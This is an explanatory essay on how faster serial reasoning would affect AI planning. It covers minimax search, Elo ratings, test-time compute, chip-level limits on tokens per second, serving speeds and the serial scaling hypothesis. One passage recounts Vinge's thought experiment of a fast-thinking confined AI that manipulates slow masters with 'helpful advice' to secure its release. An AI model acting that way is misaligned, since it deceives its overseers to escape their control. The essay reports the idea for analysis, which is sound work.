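# How faster serial reasoning would change planning and strategic capability in AI systems

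## Thinking faster, thinking in parallel and thinking better

A serial speed-up lets a mind or machine work faster through reasoning steps that depend on one another, without changing the quality of each step. Electronic components switch far faster than nerve cells fire, and since at least the 1990s writers on artificial intelligence have discussed machines that would reason much faster than a person but no better. Some of these writers expect such a machine to out-plan everyone else.

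Suppose two ferry companies compete on one route, and each has a single planner who sets fares and sailings. The planners are equally skilled and use the same data, but one gets a year of thinking for every week the other gets. The faster planner's plans may improve without winning proportionately more trade. If revenue depends mostly on the weather, even a much better plan may gain the company little, whereas a slight improvement may be enough to win a close contest.

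### What counts as a serial speed-up

Suppose each reasoning step takes time t and needs the result of the step before it. In a period T, the planner completes T/t steps. A serial speed-up of k shortens each step to t/k, so the planner completes k times as many steps in the same period. For the faster ferry planner, k is 52. She starts with the same knowledge as her rival, draws the same sorts of inference and makes errors at the same rate per step. Her conclusions may still be better than his because a conclusion rests on many steps, but it is disputed whether more steps of the same quality produce a better plan.

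A planner who thinks 52 times faster can reach the same plan in 1/52 of the time or think 52 times as long before the same deadline. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, an analysis of the economics and risks of faster computing, Sandberg (2018) counts both among the benefits of speed. Some results are valuable because they come before something else happens, such as a diagnosis made before a disease turns serious. Others previously took too long to obtain, such as a calculation that used to take years and now takes hours.

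Speed is also relative. Sandberg points out that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. When the slower ferry company gives its own planner the same 52-fold speed-up, both firms may plan better, but neither has a lead in thinking time. Tides, engines and passengers move no faster than before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), in a passage that Milan (2024) quotes at length in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom imagines an emulation, a working computer model of a human brain, that runs 10,000 times faster than the original. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, which is about right, since four hours at that rate come to about four and a half years. When a friend drops a teacup, the emulation watches it fall for several hours, although a fall of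 one metre would give it about an hour and a quarter. It has time to order a replacement, but the shop's delivery takes as long as it would for anyone else.

Speedup factors as large as 10,000 come from comparing transistors with neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, gives the calculation. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike, the machine is still 10,000 times faster. Because those operations run in series, the result is an estimate of k and not of total computing power. It describes what hardware would permit if someone knew which operations to run, not the speed of any existing AI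 system, which researchers can measure directly.

A system can finish a task sooner by using a method with fewer steps, so a shorter completion time does not prove a serial speed-up. Sandberg's example is the fast Fourier transform, a way of breaking a signal into its frequencies. For N data points, the number of operations grows as N² with the direct method but as N log N with the fast one. For a million points, that is roughly a trillion operations against 20 million, a reduction of about 50,000-fold that comes from better reasoning rather than a faster processor.

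### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book describes three ways an intellect could far outdo human beings, and entries on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki restate his definitions. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

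All three definitions are relative to present-day minds. A serial speed-up is defined without that comparison. It can apply to a chess program, a language model or a mediocre ferry planner, and the result need not be superhuman at anything. Bostrom's speed superintelligence is the special case in which the reasoner starts at human level and k is very large.

In a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) put the speed of an artificial neuron at a million times that of a biological one, but suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter even more than processing power and memory. He also listed copying as an advantage, because each new copy of a machine intellect would start with everything its predecessors had learned.

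Copies are easy to confuse with speed because fifty-two planners working for a week put in as much labour as one planner working for a year, but they can't use that time in the same way. The fifty-two can each estimate the cost of a different timetable, but until someone has chosen one, they can't work out how a rival will respond to it or how to respond in turn. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives an everyday example. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one, depending on how much their search times vary and whether they find a clever way to divide the work.

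The notes conclude from this that, in general, a fast individual can do anything a comparable collective can do at least as well, because the individual never has to split the task and has no communication overhead. They also raise the objection that a group often contains people with different knowledge and different approaches, and answer that one fast thinker could try varied approaches at different times. That answer works for approaches but less well for knowledge. If one of the fifty-two used to work for the rival company, the single planner can't discover what that colleague remembers just by thinking more. The objection mostly doesn't apply to identical copies of one system, since they share whatever they know, and the comparison then depends on how far the task can be divided. Some tasks can hardly be divided at all. Sandberg mentions the motion of three bodies under one another's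 gravity, where each stretch of the path has to be calculated from the one before.

Organisations show another difference between having more thinkers and thinking faster. In an example from the reading-group notes, a thief takes chewing gum from a shop belonging to Target, the American retail chain. An employee can respond about as fast as any private person would, but the company adds no problem-solving at that moment. It did its thinking months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. A serial speed-up therefore helps most in situations that nobody foresaw, since a large, slow planner can already do well in those it has foreseen.

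### A dog's mind, run fast

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay that brought the idea of a technological "singularity" to a wide audience, distinguishes between the speed of a mind and its quality. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something beyond that, which he found hard to describe. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind sped up many times over, and whether the dog would gain any human insight after living through a thousand years this way. He left the question open but plainly expected the answer to be no.

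In the same essay, Vinge nevertheless credits speed alone with a good deal of power. He imagines a prisoner confined to a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of subjective time, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring about a release. When one of the masters pauses for a minute, the prisoner has nearly two years to prepare the next remark. The two thought experiments are compatible. People can solve problems like talking their way out of a house if they have enough time, so the extra time helps the prisoner. Dogs can't prove theorems, so a dog would get no closer to a proof in a thousand years than in a week.

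There is a serious argument against treating the quality of reasoning as separate from its speed. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that one simple machine, given the right instructions and enough paper, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. If reasoning is computation, then a patient clerk with a pencil and a rulebook can work through the steps of a far better reasoner and reach the same answers, only later. A fast enough clerk would remove the delay too, so speed seems able to supply everything we mean by "quality".

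The argument requires more than the premise that reasoning is computation. The clerk also needs room to store all the intermediate results, and a rulebook, which nobody has written for a mind better than any that now exists. Simulation also slows the reasoner down. If the clerk takes s steps to reproduce one step of the better reasoner, a clerk with speed-up k runs that reasoner at k/s of its natural speed. With illustrative values of a billion for s and 10,000 for k, the simulated reasoner would need more than eleven years for an hour's thought. The argument does not apply to a dog, because a dog cannot follow a rulebook. Vinge partly concedes this in an aside, saying that a dog's mind might be a different matter if someone cleverly rewired it before running it at high speed.

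So the disagreement is largely about what stays fixed when a mind has more time to think. Those who believe speed can replace quality assume that the reasoner can follow any instructions and that it has, or will find, good ones. In his example, Vinge assumes that the animal's repertoire stays the same however long it thinks. Humans fall somewhere in between, since they follow written rules and invent better methods, though the invention has sometimes taken centuries. According to the reading-group notes, Bostrom's book distinguishes between direct and indirect reach. Each form of superintelligence is directly good at different tasks, but each could eventually create the others, so indirectly they can all do the same things. A fast mind of ordinary quality might, for example, spend its extra years designing a better one.

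Turing's result establishes that enough speed would suffice, but not how much is enough. At infinite speed the claim sounds almost trivial. Sandberg cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the idea that infinitely fast calculation becomes perfect rationality, but calls the promise "somewhat illusory". One problem is that a fast decision may rest on very little data. For a speedup of 52 times, or even 10,000 times, what matters is how much extra thinking it takes to match a given improvement in judgement. That amount varies from task to task, and researchers can measure it in games.

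### Planning as search

Vinge describes human foresight as the ability to run "what if's" in the head. Natural selection also solves problems, but it tests each variation on living animals. People test most of their ideas in thought, which Vinge thinks lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Planning, in this sense, means choosing an action by working out the likely outcomes beforehand. Computer scientists represent it as a search through a tree of possibilities.

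The *state* is the ferry route's current fares, sailings and bookings. The planner considers two *actions*, cutting fares or adding a sailing, and the rival can match or ignore either one. Each combination leads to an *outcome*, which is a new state. The planner gives each outcome a number for how good it looks for her, called the *evaluation*. A *ply* is one move by one party, so the tree of her move and the rival's reply is two plies deep, with four end positions.

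| Her move | Rival ignores it | Rival matches it | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut fares | +9 | −5 | −5 |
| Add a sailing | +2 | +1 | +1 |

Cutting fares would be the better move if the rival chose its reply by tossing a coin, with an average of 2 against 1.5 for adding a sailing. But the rival chooses deliberately. If it loses whatever the planner gains, as in chess, it will match the fare cut and leave her at −5. She does better to add a sailing, which guarantees her at least +1. Game theorists call this rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case minimax. The guarantee is only as reliable as the evaluations it is based on, and the rule is too pessimistic when the two sides' interests are not strictly opposed. A fare war can hurt both ferry companies, so a planner with good reason to think the rival would avoid one might sensibly cut fares.

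Suppose the planner now has time to search one more ply, her own next move after the rival's reply. She finds that, once the rival has matched the fare cut, she can sign up the island's hotels to sell her tickets, and she evaluates the resulting position at +4. No other follow-up changes any of the other numbers. Because she chooses the move at that point, the −5 becomes +4. The worst case for cutting fares is now +4, which beats adding a sailing. The extra ply changes her decision, even though she evaluates positions the same way as before.

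Looking three plies ahead instead of two means examining more positions. With two options at every turn, the two-ply tree contains 2 + 4 = 6 positions beyond the starting one, and the three-ply tree contains 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. If each position takes the same time to examine, she must think about 2.3 times as fast to see the hotel deal by the same deadline. Trees with more options per turn grow much faster.

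A planner with better judgement would not have needed the third ply. He would have sensed some opportunity in the position after the matched fare cut and scored it well above −5 straight away. In cases like this, search can substitute for judgement, and speed for quality. But suppose the first planner's list of possible actions never includes a deal with hotels. Then she has the same problem as the dog, because the deal is missing from the tree at every depth and she could search for a thousand years without finding it.

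### Elo ratings

To say how much an extra ply or an extra hour is worth, one needs a scale of playing strength. Most research on games uses the one that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised for tournament chess. The difference D between two players' ratings predicts the expected score E of the stronger player:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64 per game, or 64 points from a hundred games. A rating lead of 400 points gives 0.91 per game. The formula doesn't give the split between wins, draws and losses, so 64 points could come from 64 wins and 36 losses, or from 28 wins and 72 draws.

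Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Each additional 100 points of difference multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by about 1.78, so 400 points multiply it by ten. The same rating gain therefore adds less to a player's expected score once that player is well ahead. Going from level to a 100-point lead adds 14 percentage points, while going from a 400-point lead to a 500-point lead adds fewer than four. An Elo gain from faster thinking measures advantage over particular opponents in a particular game. It does not carry over directly to planning ferry routes, which doesn't involve repeated games under the same rules.

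### Test-time compute

Research on language models, which produce text one short piece (a *token*) at a time, uses another measure. *Test-time compute* is the computation a system uses while answering a question or choosing a move, as opposed to the computation used to train it. More test-time compute often brings better answers, but such results don't by themselves show what faster thinking would do, because the measure adds up all the work, whether it was done in sequence or in parallel.

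Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and can use 64,000 tokens on a problem. It can write one long chain of reasoning in 640 seconds, or 64 copies can each write a 1,000-token attempt in parallel in 10 seconds, with a vote to pick the answer. With a serial speed-up of 64, the model could write the long chain in 10 seconds too.

| Way of working | Total tokens | Longest chain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
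| One chain, normal speed | 64,000 | 64,000 | 640 seconds |
| 64 copies side by side | 64,000 | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| One chain, speed-up of 64 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 10 seconds |

Every row uses the same test-time compute, counted in tokens, although the long chains take somewhat more arithmetic operations because the model refers back to a longer text. The serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain, differs by a factor of 64, and so does the time. An experiment in which scores rise as a model writes longer chains therefore indicates what a faster model could achieve before the same deadline. If scores rise because more copies make separate attempts, the experiment has measured the benefit of running more copies. The same distinction applies to search in games. Two processors can explore two branches of a tree at once, so a program that examines twice as many positions per second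 may have become faster or may only have gained a second processor.

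## How fast AI systems think and how speed is measured

Estimates of how much faster machines think than people, or could think, range from no faster to a million times faster. They differ mainly because they rely on different definitions of one step of thought, and because some are for future machines while others are for current systems.

### The argument from transistors

The 10,000-fold estimate in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* depends on how many transistor switches it takes to do the work of one neural spike. The supplement starts with a crude device in which each neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuits determine which neurons fire next. That device would run at full transistor speed, but it probably couldn't do a brain's work, because real spikes vary in strength and fixed circuits can't learn. So the supplement allows a thousand switches per spike, as if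 the spike's strength changed a thousand times along its path and each change depended on the last.

This allowance covers the information that a spike carries, but not the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires. The supplement gives no measurement for that calculation, only the expectation that it wouldn't need many more than a thousand switches in series, since biological computation tends to be parallel.

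### What a processor does in a nanosecond

Ege Erdil, a researcher who later modelled the speed of language models in detail, objected to this kind of comparison in a 2024 essay, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A one-gigahertz processor ticks once a nanosecond, but it finishes nothing useful in that time. On the A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, fetching a number from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, however small they are. If they are large enough for the chip to work near its rated capacity, it takes about 100 microseconds.

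A large language model might have 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications, and every multiplication needs the result of the one before. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model can write 50 tokens a second in a single chain. Each token takes about 28 million clock cycles. Larger models tend to be slower. Erdil noted that GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5, although he would call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task.

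He concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and he preferred to compare total computation. He put the brain at about 10^15 operations per second, enough to run those models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But total computation is a poor measure of serial speed, since adding another chip doubles it without shortening any chain of reasoning. The figure of 50 tokens per second depended on the owner wanting to keep the chip busy, so it was not a physical limit. The 200 multiplications would take under a millisecond at 4.5 microseconds each.

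One reader who replied to the essay noted that a neuron firing doesn't correspond to a useful piece of thinking either. That is fair, but comparing clock speeds is still valid only if brains and processors need similar numbers of basic steps. Another reader estimated that a human reaction of 300 milliseconds leaves time for about 187 layers of neurons to fire in turn. A reaction and a token aren't really equivalent units, but the difference between 187 steps for a reaction and 28 million for a token cancels most of the transistor's speed advantage.

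Much of that waste comes from moving numbers around a processor that many calculations share. An engineer who works on AI chips suggested giving each of the 175 billion connections in a model the size of GPT-3 its own multiplier. The engineer estimated that this machine would run at one to two million times the speed of the brain and use about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, the A100's successor. Erdil replied that a single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, so the speed of light would limit its clock to roughly 300 kilohertz. Thousands of small chips with optical links would avoid the slow clock, but signals would still have to travel between them. The engineer conceded that nobody is likely to build such a machine, because the same silicon would earn more as slower, shared hardware.

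Another reply compared the power density of a desktop processor, about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, with that of a brain, about 0.01. Higher power usually permits a faster clock, so this is decent evidence that brains are far from any physical speed limit. Faster hardware helps only once somebody knows how to run the brain's computation in silicon.

The calculation could also be done in far fewer sequential steps. With enough hardware, multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes only about log N steps in sequence. For N = 10,000 that is around 15 steps, so 200 multiplications would need about 3,000, some 9,000 times fewer than the ticks a real chip takes. A machine would get the full speedup only if data moved instantly. The hardware argument is therefore reasonably sound as a claim about machines someone might one day build, but nearly useless for estimating the speed of present ones.

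### Four measures and a worked example

Apart from clock rate, three measures are in common use. The first is output speed in tokens per second. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, a comparison by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, counts the tokens received per second once the model has begun to answer, which excludes any wait beforehand. The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Opus 4.7 Fast Mode Guide* reports that the model's new tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) produces up to 35 percent more tokens for the same input. A model could therefore output more tokens per second without producing words any faster.

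The time to first token is the wait before a model starts to respond, and it works like a reaction time. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by the robotics developer evjang, put it at about 500 milliseconds for a typical model of the time. That allows one or two responses a second, while human conversation switches about five to ten times a second.

The remaining measure is the time taken to finish a task that a skilled person can also do. It comes closest to what people mean by thinking faster, and it includes everything the other measures omit, such as how many tokens a model needs. At equal output speed, an agent that uses half as many tokens finishes in half the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in its coding index.

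The figures in LMSpeed's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 vs GPT-5* show how far measures of speed can disagree. The time for an answer of n tokens is the wait for the first token plus n divided by the output speed.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1.28 s | 62.85 s | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Output speed | 47.0 tokens/s | 109.6 tokens/s | GPT-5 |
| 500-token answer | 11.9 s | 67.4 s | Sonnet 4.6 |
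| 10,000-token answer | 214 s | 154 s | GPT-5 |

One model catches up with the other at about 5,070 tokens. If both ran on current data-centre chips, their clock rates would be similar, since the A100 runs at 1.41 gigahertz and the H100 at 1.76.

GPT-5 probably spends the minute before its first token on reasoning that the user doesn't see. At its output speed, that is enough time to generate nearly 6,900 tokens. LMSpeed also lists 20 tests of GPT-5 through a reseller where the first token came after 1.2 seconds, so the wait seems to depend heavily on how the model is set up. The slower start may also be worthwhile. Comparing two models' speeds on a question makes sense only if both can answer it, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, LMSpeed lists scores of 26.5 percent for GPT-5 and 13.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

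By Erdil's rough figures, a quick typist writes a word a second and 50 tokens make about 20 words, so a person would need about 200 seconds to type the 500-token answer. Sonnet 4.6 produces it 17 times as fast, and GPT-5 three times as fast. Typing speed is a poor measure of thinking speed, though, and Erdil warned that the same reasoning would make a pocket calculator a faster thinker than GPT-4. One of his readers suggested comparing people and machines on the hardest tasks that both can do, and guessed that language models were already 10 to 100 times faster on those. The reader added that a model that needs long searches for hard problems might become slower than a person on them while remaining faster on easy ones.

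### What limits one chain of tokens

To write one token, a language model passes the text so far through all its layers. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates the shortest time this can take. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes, and the processor has to read all of them from memory for every token. A single H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so it would need 42 milliseconds per token if the weights fit in its memory. The arithmetic for one token would take only about 0.14 milliseconds, so the chip would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

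The obvious remedy is to divide the weights among several chips, so that each reads only its share. But after each multiplication the chips have to combine their partial results before any of them can go on. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer, which makes 320 per token for an 80-layer model, and each exchange takes longer as more chips join in. In the simplest version of his model, the time per token on n chips, in milliseconds, is

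t = 42.4/n + 0.64 × (√n − 1)

where 42.4/n is the time for reading and the rest is the time for communication.

| Chips | Reading | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower because of delay in the network. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Epoch AI's shorter account of the work Erdil did there, calls this delay a critical bottleneck. Without the delay, a provider could quadruple the speed each time it doubled the cost per token.

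Splitting the work across chips speeds up each token, but the model can't start the next token until the current one is finished, because each token is computed from the ones before it. A chain of 10,000 tokens on this model involves 3.2 million exchanges between chips, all in sequence.

Two rules of thumb follow from the model. First, speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well: the best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Second, speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth raises speed by only about 26 percent. Erdil estimates that the maximum serial speed of Llama 3 70B rose from 105 tokens a second on the V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, a gain of about 45 percent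 over three generations of chips.

### Paying for speed

Speculative decoding partly overcomes the limit of generating one token at a time. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass, which takes hardly longer than producing a single token. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token, and the process repeats from there. The rejection rule gives every possible text exactly the same probability as if the large model had generated it alone, so quality does not change. If the large model accepts each token with probability 0.8 and the draft is five tokens long, Erdil's formula gives an average of about 3.4 tokens per round. With a draft model ten times as fast as the large one, generation is about 2.2 times faster. For the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, Erdil estimated that serial speed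 would roughly double, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, while the cost per million tokens would rise 12 percent, from $6.54 to $7.33.

A provider that wants more speed has to serve fewer users at once, because every extra user adds traffic between the chips. Smaller batches cost far more, since a chip spends so long reading the model's weights that it can serve many users with each reading, up to about 300 on an H100 before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which costs fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48.

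The final increases in speed are the most expensive. In Erdil's full model, an efficient set-up for Llama 3.1 405B generates 61 tokens a second for each of 58 users, at $1.31 per million tokens. The fastest set-up reaches 122 tokens a second, with 48 chips devoted to one user. At his price of $2 an hour per chip, this costs nearly $220 per million tokens, so doubling the speed raises the cost more than 160-fold. Letting a few more users share the chips would cut the cost steeply for a small loss of speed.

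Other designs keep the weights on the processor. Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate, can read its own memory at 21,000 terabytes a second, according to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). That is about 5,800 times the rate of an H100, and it would cut the time needed to read Llama 3 70B's weights from 42 milliseconds to 7 microseconds. But each chip holds only 44 gigabytes, so the model would need four chips, and Dean estimates that each costs $2–3 million, compared with $40,000 for an H100.

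### Serving speeds in 2025 and 2026

Most frontier models generate between 45 and 110 tokens a second. Besides the two in the worked example, the blog Build Fast with AI gives about 61 for Claude Opus 4.7, though this isn't the developer's figure. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 for the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's largest model, which has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. It would be much slower if it used them all.

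Anthropic also sells a faster mode. According to its developer documentation, *Fast mode*, the same model produces output up to 2.5 times as fast with no change in capability, though the wait for the first token may not be shorter. If this is accurate, the mode is almost exactly a serial speed-up, with k at most 2.5. At the full 2.5 times, Opus 4.7 would go from 61 tokens a second to about 150.

The price of fast mode has changed quickly. When it first appeared, for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported a charge of $150 per million output tokens, against $25 at normal speed. Later in 2026, Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for Claude Code, its programming tool, listed $40 for Opus 5.5 and $80 for Fable 5.2. Some customers evidently value speed highly. To reproduce the speeds that providers chose in 2024, Erdil had to assume that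 a token's value rises with roughly the cube of the speed at which it arrives. On that assumption, a token that arrives 2.5 times as fast is worth about 16 times as much, while fast mode originally cost six times the normal price.

The fastest services use on-chip memory. *The Economics of LLM Inference*, by mlechner, reports that OpenAI, together with Cerebras, offers a version of its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex at 1,000 tokens a second. That is around ten times the usual rate for frontier models and well above the ceilings of 106 to 215 that Erdil calculated for five large models on H100s, which apply only to that hardware. Developers can also make a model faster by shrinking it, so a faster version is a serial speed-up only if it reasons as well as the ordinary one.

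### The speeds assumed in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario about a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research. Dean's forecast, a supplement to the scenario, gives figures for how fast those systems think.

| Quarter of 2027 | Tokens per second | Copies | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 230 | 300,000 | 10 trillion |
| Second | 290 | 400,000 | 10 trillion |
| Third | 360 | 500,000 | 5 trillion |
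| Fourth | 430 | 600,000 | 2 trillion |

The first of these speeds is two to five times what frontier models reached at normal speed in 2025 and 2026, and the last is four to nine times. The scenario's speeds in tokens per second are therefore not extreme, and the Cerebras service is already faster than anything in the table. The hard part is running hundreds of thousands of copies of models this large at such speeds.

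Dean translates the speeds into an average of about 20 times human thinking speed. The forecast's summary gives 50 times, or 500 words a second, for a million copies at the end of 2027. These figures don't agree, because if 20 times human speed corresponds to the table's average of about 330 tokens a second, then 430 tokens a second is 26 times human speed, not 50.

The figure of 500 words a second also implies that a person thinks at ten words a second, while Erdil's typist produced one. A model that writes 50 tokens a second is 20 times as fast as the typist but only twice as fast as the person in Dean's estimate. Nobody has settled how many words per second people think, so any multiple of "human speed" could be wrong by a factor of ten even when the model's speed is agreed.

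Dean also shows that running a model faster means running fewer copies of it on the same chips. A thousand of the inference chips that he expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of the ten-trillion-weight model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second arrangement is 30 times faster but produces about 15 times fewer tokens in total. Its speed also depends on the ten chips working on each copy exchanging data without delay, whereas communication between chips limits speed in Erdil's model.

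Erdil's rules of thumb offer a rough check on the 230 tokens a second that Dean assumes for early 2027. Providers achieved 400 tokens a second with an 8-billion-weight model, which the square-root rule reduces to about 11 for a model with ten trillion weights. Dean's future chip has some 220 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, which multiplies speed by six under the cube-root rule, and speculative decoding might double it again. That gives about 136 tokens a second. The calculation applies both rules far outside the range in which anyone has tested them, however, and the future chip might well make up the difference because it has the silicon of 60 H100s in one device, which shortens the distance that data has to travel.

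## When more machines cannot replace more steps in sequence

Running fewer, faster copies of a model on the same chips produces far fewer tokens in total, according to Dean's figures. That makes sense only if one long chain of reasoning can reach results that a much larger number of short chains can't. For some tasks there are good reasons to think it can, though no proof. For others, the short chains do nearly as well, or better.

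### Depth and work

A clerk who adds up a million numbers one at a time makes about a million additions in a row. Half a million clerks could add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. The total work is about a million additions either way, but the serial depth falls from a million to 20.

Dividing some tasks among more machines hardly speeds them up. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku, a puzzle in which every row, column and box of a grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. In an easy puzzle, the printed digits already determine many of the blanks, so several people could fill in different ones at the same time. In a hard puzzle, most blanks depend on other blanks, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much work as one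 hard puzzle, but fifty helpers would finish the stack far sooner and would hardly speed up the hard one.

The helpers could still guess. If a blank could hold either of two digits, two helpers can each assume one of them and continue until one helper reaches a contradiction. But ten such guesses need 1,024 helpers, and twenty need more than a million. According to Liu and colleagues, the same tradeoff applies to neural networks. A network can often use fewer layers, but only if each layer becomes exponentially wider.

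According to Liu and colleagues' Serial Scaling Hypothesis, progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more computation in sequence, and more parallel computation isn't enough.

### The circuit value problem

The theory behind the hypothesis comes from the study of logic circuits. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes in 0s and 1s and outputs a single 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1. The circuit value problem is to find a given circuit's output for a given input. The obvious method is to order the gates so that each comes after the gates that feed it, then evaluate them one by one. Each step is trivial, but nobody knows a general way to skip steps.

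Liu and colleagues count a problem as parallel if circuits can solve it with a gate count that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, N, and a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log N. Adding a list of numbers in pairs easily qualifies, since doubling the list adds only one round. This class of problems is called TC, and they define an inherently serial problem as one outside it. The larger class P contains every problem that a single machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of N.

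The circuit value problem is as hard to parallelise as any problem in P. Every problem in P can be turned into a question about a circuit, and the conversion is itself easy to do in parallel, so a fast parallel method for circuits would give us one for every problem in P. Problems with this property are called P-complete. Theorists have identified many of them but have not found a fast parallel method for any.

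That is decent evidence that inherently serial problems exist, but it isn't proof, because nobody has shown that TC and P are different. Liu and colleagues assume they are, as most specialists do, and accept that their division between serial and parallel problems would fail otherwise.

The label "inherently serial" also leaves room for large gains from parallel hardware. Suppose a circuit has a million gates, arranged in a thousand layers of a thousand. A thousand machines can evaluate it one layer at a time and finish in a thousand rounds instead of a million, a thousandfold speedup. The conjecture implies only that no method can reduce the number of rounds to something like 20 for every such circuit. With the layer-by-layer method, adding more machines beyond the first thousand saves no time, so any further speedup has to come from faster gates.

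Circuits matter to planners because parts of the world behave like them. Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours, according to eight rules. With a suitable starting row, this system can carry out any computation, so in general the only way to learn what the thousandth row looks like is to work out the 999 before it. Idealised billiard balls can also emulate a computer. Running many simulations in parallel averages out the effects of chance, but each simulation still has to run from beginning to end. If 52 ferry planners each simulate a possible summer at the same time, each still has to simulate June before July.

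### What a written chain of thought adds

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 96 layers takes 96 steps in sequence to produce its next token, whether the prompt is ten words long or ten thousand. Each layer does its many calculations in parallel. Theorists have proved that a single pass through a fixed number of layers, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. If the conjecture about TC and P is right, a single pass cannot solve the circuit value problem for large circuits.

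A model gets around the limit by writing, since every pass can build on the tokens from earlier passes. Liu and colleagues count 96 × 32,768 = 3,145,728 sequential steps for a 96-layer model that writes 32,768 tokens. Such a model can evaluate a circuit by writing down the value of each gate in turn. Other theorists have shown that a transformer can solve any problem in P if the length of its chain of thought can grow as a fixed power of the problem's size. Their result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

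Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, tested the limit on short computer programs that could jump forward, skipping some lines, but never back. Whether a line runs depends on the lines before it, so the only way to find the result is to follow the program through. Transformers and other models that take in a whole sequence at once did well up to a certain program depth, then their accuracy dropped sharply. A one-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one item at a time and carries a memory forward, handled substantially deeper programs. Keiblinger expects a parallel model to fail once the number of dependent operations exceeds some constant times its number of layers. Writing down conclusions may not fully solve this for an AI agent that works for hours on a computer, because when it acts it still has to form a correct picture from a very long record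 of what has happened.

Running many steps in sequence doesn't guarantee much serial depth. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and gradually cleans up the whole picture, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying network has constant depth, is well trained and produces an output of fixed complexity, these steps add only a constant amount of depth, however many there are. They point out that image quality stops improving after about 300 steps, and that one diffusion language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. Past that point, faster hardware would produce the output sooner but wouldn't improve it.

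### A decision problem built from circuits

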